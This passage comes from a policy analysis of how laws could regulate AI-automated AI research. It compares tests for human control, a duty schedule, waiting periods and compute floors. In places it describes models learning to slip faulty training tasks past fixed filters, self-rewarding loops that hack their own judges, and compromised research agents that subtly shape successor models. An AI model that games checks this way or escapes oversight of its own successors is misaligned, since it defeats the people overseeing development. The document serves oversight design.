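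*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is about the speed of AI development, and Pistillo and colleagues cite it alongside Amodei's essay as a call to pace the leading edge of AI. Lifland, one of its authors, has elsewhere supported a cap on the computing power for capabilities research and a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own AI R&D. Neither measure requires an exemption for code completion or chatbots, because researchers could use any tool within the limits. An inspector enforcing the cap would have to distinguish capabilities research from other computing, and one enforcing the waiting period would need a record of when each model first worked on its successor.

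| Instrument | Property measured | Legal force | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Capability, as help to researchers | Voluntary policy | Adequate safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Capability or speed | Voluntary policy | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed | Voluntary policy | Security level 3 recommended; safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
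| Google DeepMind, automation | Capability | Voluntary policy | Security level 4 recommended; safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Capability or speed | Voluntary policy | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in two competitive situations |
| Anthropic, fully autonomous research | Human involvement | Voluntary policy | The Risk Report must cover the model |
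| Whitesides bill | Self-improvement | Bill | Monitoring |
| FRONTIER Act | General risks of leading models | Bill | Risk frameworks and emergency powers |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Risk of losing control | Draft bill | Little or no disclosure specific to research automation |
| California agency report | Human involvement, as automation levels | Recommendation | Mandatory reporting |
| *A Narrow Path* | Use of trained AI to improve AI | Proposal | Prohibition, with licences for larger models |
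| MIRI draft agreement | Computing power and type of research | Draft treaty | Prohibition, with tracking of chips |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Speed | Proposal | Slower development |

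## Both tests applied to the same eight cases

A legislator could adopt the experiment-choice test, the loop-closure test or a rule that combines them. The eight cases below show what each would prohibit.

The verdicts depend on how a law defines each test. Here, a person must choose the question behind each experiment, including what the experiment changes, and may select AI outputs for training individually, in batches or by a fixed rule. The last two columns are rough judgements of how much each case adds to the two harms.

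| Case | Experiment-choice test | Loop-closure test | Control harm | Speed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI completes lines of code in a training codebase | Pass | Pass | Small | Small |
| 2. A chat model suggests a training method and a person implements it | Pass | Pass | Small | Small |
| 3. An agent writes a data loader and a person reviews it | Pass | Pass, if she reads it | Small, if she reads it | Small |
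| 4. An agent runs 500 small experiments towards a human-set metric and a person picks the winner | Fail, unless she named what to change | Pass | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5. The same, but the winner enters the next training recipe automatically | Fail, unless she named what to change | Fail | Large | Moderate |
| 6. A model writes and grades training tasks under a filter a person approved | Pass | Pass, if the filter and grader stay fixed | Moderate | Moderate |
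| 7. People set the direction weekly, AI does the rest, and progress doubles | Fail, unless they named the questions | Fail | Large | Large |
| 8. A system sets its own agenda, then trains and promotes its successor | Fail | Fail | Large | Large |

Code completion and the suggested method are uncontroversial. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A system that promotes its own successor fails under any reading of the tests, but it remains hypothetical. RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

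### The disputed verdicts and the evidence for them

A data loader reads documents from storage and feeds them into training. If it drops long documents or repeats one source, the fault affects every later update of the weights, so the verdict depends on what the reviewer does. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* describes how the developer Theo Browne had Claude Opus 5.5 convert a compiler into another programming language, producing 1.3 million lines of code. The result passes all 181,711 converted tests, and Browne never read it. Someone who reviewed a data loader by running tests without reading the code would know that it handles the tested cases, but a loader that also added undeclared documents might pass every test.

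An inspector would need a record of the files the reviewer opened, and could plant a fault, such as a loader that skips one document in fifty. Thomas Cao of Tufts University, quoted in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. The inspector could also compare the documents that went into the loader with those that came out, a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

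The agent that runs 500 experiments fails the experiment-choice test because the person gave it only a metric. If she had asked which of several learning-rate schedules works best, the same 500 runs would pass. The inspector therefore needs to see the instructions she gave before the search began.

On a literal reading of the loop-closure test, each of the 500 small models is a successor because it learns from code that the agent wrote. On that reading, AI outputs entered a successor's training 500 times before anyone looked. A law could avoid this overly broad result by covering only models that the company keeps for further training, release or research work.

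Picking the winner may also take judgement. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of half a point across identical runs. Even if none of the 500 changes has any effect, the best score will be about 1.5 points above the average, because the largest of 500 random draws lies about three standard deviations up. Someone who simply takes the top score does no more than a script would. If she reruns the top ten changes five times each, the search grows by only a tenth, and the random variation in each average falls to about 0.2 points. The inspector should look for such reruns and ask her to explain why the winner works. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing this kind of understanding.

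When the winner enters the training recipe automatically, a person's approval of the rule "adopt the highest score" counts only if she first examined what the rule lets through. She can't do that in an open-ended search, where the next winner could be a new architecture or a change to the data. The company has a better argument that she approved the change if the search covers five filter cutoffs and she has read samples of the text at each. Evidence that nobody selected the winner is easy to obtain, such as a recipe that changed four seconds after a search ended at three in the morning.

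Task writing and grading is the hardest case for the loop-closure test, because the tasks can change even when the filter is fixed. Suppose 10% of the tasks a model writes are faulty, and the filter admits 90% of the good ones and 2% of the faulty ones. Only about 0.25% of the admitted tasks are faulty. If the model learns to write faulty tasks that get past the filter half the time, that share rises to almost 6%, even though the filter is still the one the person approved. Chen and colleagues observe that "self-rewarding loops hack their own judges", so having the model also grade its own tasks adds a second weakness.

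An inspector would need hashes of the filter and the grader from the day of approval and the end of the run, to show that neither changed. Someone should also read a fresh sample of tasks from the end of the run. On average, a sample of 300 would contain about one faulty task at the original rate and about 17 at the higher one. The law could make the approval expire unless the company repeats this check.

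The verdict on weekly direction depends on what the weekly plan contains. A plan such as "Improve the model's programming" leaves agents to choose the questions, and because AI does the rest, no person selects the training material either. People are more closely involved in current practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* confirms that people still set research priorities, and OpenAI says they decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The inspector would need the weekly plans, and records of who approved each batch of data and each large run.

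A company could pass both tests without slowing down much. At its weekly meeting, staff could choose 20 questions from a list the agents had drafted, spending 15 minutes on each, or five hours in total. They could also read samples from every new batch of data. Agents would still run hundreds of experiments under each question, so progress might remain close to double the old pace.

Whether progress has really doubled is a separate dispute, which records of human decisions can't settle. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the obvious real example. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to the redacted evidence and to Anthropic's approaching share offering, for which it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports other sceptics' argument that rapidly growing spending on computing power seems to drive the gains.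 An inspector would need the unredacted scores of internal models over time and the computing power behind each, and even those might not show what caused the gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that current evaluations don't identify how better AI research ability affects the productivity of later development.

### False alarms and misses

The experiment-choice test wrongly flags the 500 small experiments if the person examines the winner carefully and the agents can't affect anything outside the search. Its clearest miss is the model that writes and grades training tasks, because that model's faults can pass into its successor.

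The loop-closure test wrongly flags a company that automatically adopts a faster way to do the same arithmetic, like the matrix multiplication method that AlphaEvolve found. It also misses ideas that people carry from a model to its successor, and the amount of judgement those people add could change quickly. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* thought he was better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

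Some self-improvement involves no training. *ReSI* (2026) describes AIDE², a research agent that rewrites itself, starting each round from the last accepted rewrite. If only the agent's program changes and the model's weights stay the same, the loop-closure test does not cover it. A drafter could extend the test to such cases by treating an agent's program and tools as part of the successor. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) explains the appeal of self-improving agents by noting that ordinary research agents make training or other products more efficient but leave the research process itself as inefficient as before. The paper adds that it remains unclear how well existing self-improvement loops can make leading AI research more efficient.

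Both tests permit the company that chooses its questions weekly, samples its data and still doubles its pace. Anyone who fears harm from speed, as the AI Security Institute does, would consider that a failure. *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep humans in practical control but objects to policies that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI". On that view, this company should be allowed to continue, and the tests give the right result.

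A waiting period addresses speed more directly. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days and says the company may lengthen the wait. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. If a new model is ready about every five weeks, a 14-day wait still lets Anthropic use each model for about three weeks before the next one is ready. With a 60-day wait, at least one newer model would be ready before Anthropic could start using that model. Researchers can keep using older models during the wait, so even the longer one would slow progress by less than its length suggests.

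### Three ways to combine the tests

A law could prohibit research automation if a company fails either test, or only if it fails both.

| Case | Prohibit if either test fails | Prohibit only if both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion, suggested method, reviewed data loader | Allowed | Allowed |
| 500 experiments, a person picks the winner | Prohibited | Allowed |
| 500 experiments, the winner enters training automatically | Prohibited | Prohibited |
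| Tasks written and graded by a model, with a fixed filter and grader | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, but the grader changes during the run | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Weekly direction, AI does the rest | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Weekly choice of questions, with sampled batches | Allowed | Allowed |
| A system that promotes its own successor | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A rule that prohibits research failing either test stops more of the dangerous cases, but its scope depends heavily on the wording. If the law required people to select every training item, this rule would also prohibit task writing with a fixed filter, and with it most reinforcement learning. A rule that prohibits only research failing both tests would still allow such task writing, because people chose the experiments.

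That rule is also much easier to evade. A company whose search results enter training automatically could comply by having an employee accept each winner, even if she always accepts the top score. Its agents would still choose all the experiments.

The third option is to let duties rise with each decision that the company hands to AI. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recommends scaling oversight to a system's autonomy and assigning clear responsibility, on the model of financial rules that require firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. A schedule for AI research could look like this:

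| Decisions handed to AI | Duty |
|---|---|
| Neither the experiments nor the training material | Keep records of the AI outputs used in training |
| The experiments only | Also log who set each question, and let inspectors interview whoever picked the results |
| The training material only | Also have people read fresh samples, and test the successor with evaluations its own model family didn't produce |
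| Both, but a person still approves each promotion of weights | Also obtain a regulator's permission, and wait before using a new model in research |
| Both, and no person approves promotions | Prohibited |

This schedule places obligations on the company with 500 experiments without making its work illegal. It also applies before automation is complete, which matters if partial automation is already dangerous. In a letter to the UK prime minister, reported by Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute's leaders warned that once AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Errors missed at that stage could affect later generations of models.

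The drawback is that a company can treat the duties as a routine business expense, since most of the schedule regulates research and only the last row bans it. Disputes over wording would also remain, but a mistake about which row applies means too much or too little paperwork, whereas a mistake under a ban could close a research programme or leave one unchecked.

Neither test accounts for what an agent can access, but a schedule should. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. Suppose two agents each run 500 experiments, one in a sealed environment with copies of a small model and the other with permission to change the shared codebase. The two agents get the same result on each test, but the second can do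 far more damage and needs closer monitoring. Even an agent that makes few decisions could need strict oversight if it has enough access.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is studying where oversight should become stricter. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* counts changes to a system's architecture, training process or code as recursive only if the improved version makes further improvements.

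Automatically adopting a winner into a customer-service model isn't recursive by that standard, even though the company fails both tests. An agent that keeps rewriting its own program does count as recursive, but the loop-closure test misses it. A legislator could reserve the schedule's heaviest duties for recursive cases.

### What a minimum amount of computing power would exempt

Applying the law only above a minimum amount of computing power would exempt students and small companies. Running 500 five-minute experiments on one chip takes only about 42 chip-hours.

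Useful research can also take fairly little compute. AI Central reports that ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran 1,773 autonomous experiments in 20,000 chip-hours and found 105 designs for linear attention, a part of language models, with leading results in controlled tests. It invented its own search space and chose the runs. The average experiment took about 11 chip-hours. The law would exempt every experiment if its floor were 20,000 chip-hours per run, but would just cover the project if the same floor applied to a whole search.

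For the loop-closure test, the size that matters is that of the training run that receives the AI output. A 42-hour search may produce a change that goes automatically into a 60-day run on a thousand chips, or 1.44 million chip-hours. If the law prohibited only automation that fails both tests, and exempted small searches from the experiment-choice test, this company would be within the law. If failing either test were enough, the company's automation would still be prohibited because of the size of the receiving run.

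The floor would also need regular revision. Algorithms have recently become roughly three times as efficient each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If that continues, 20,000 chip-hours two years from now will accomplish as much as 180,000 do today.
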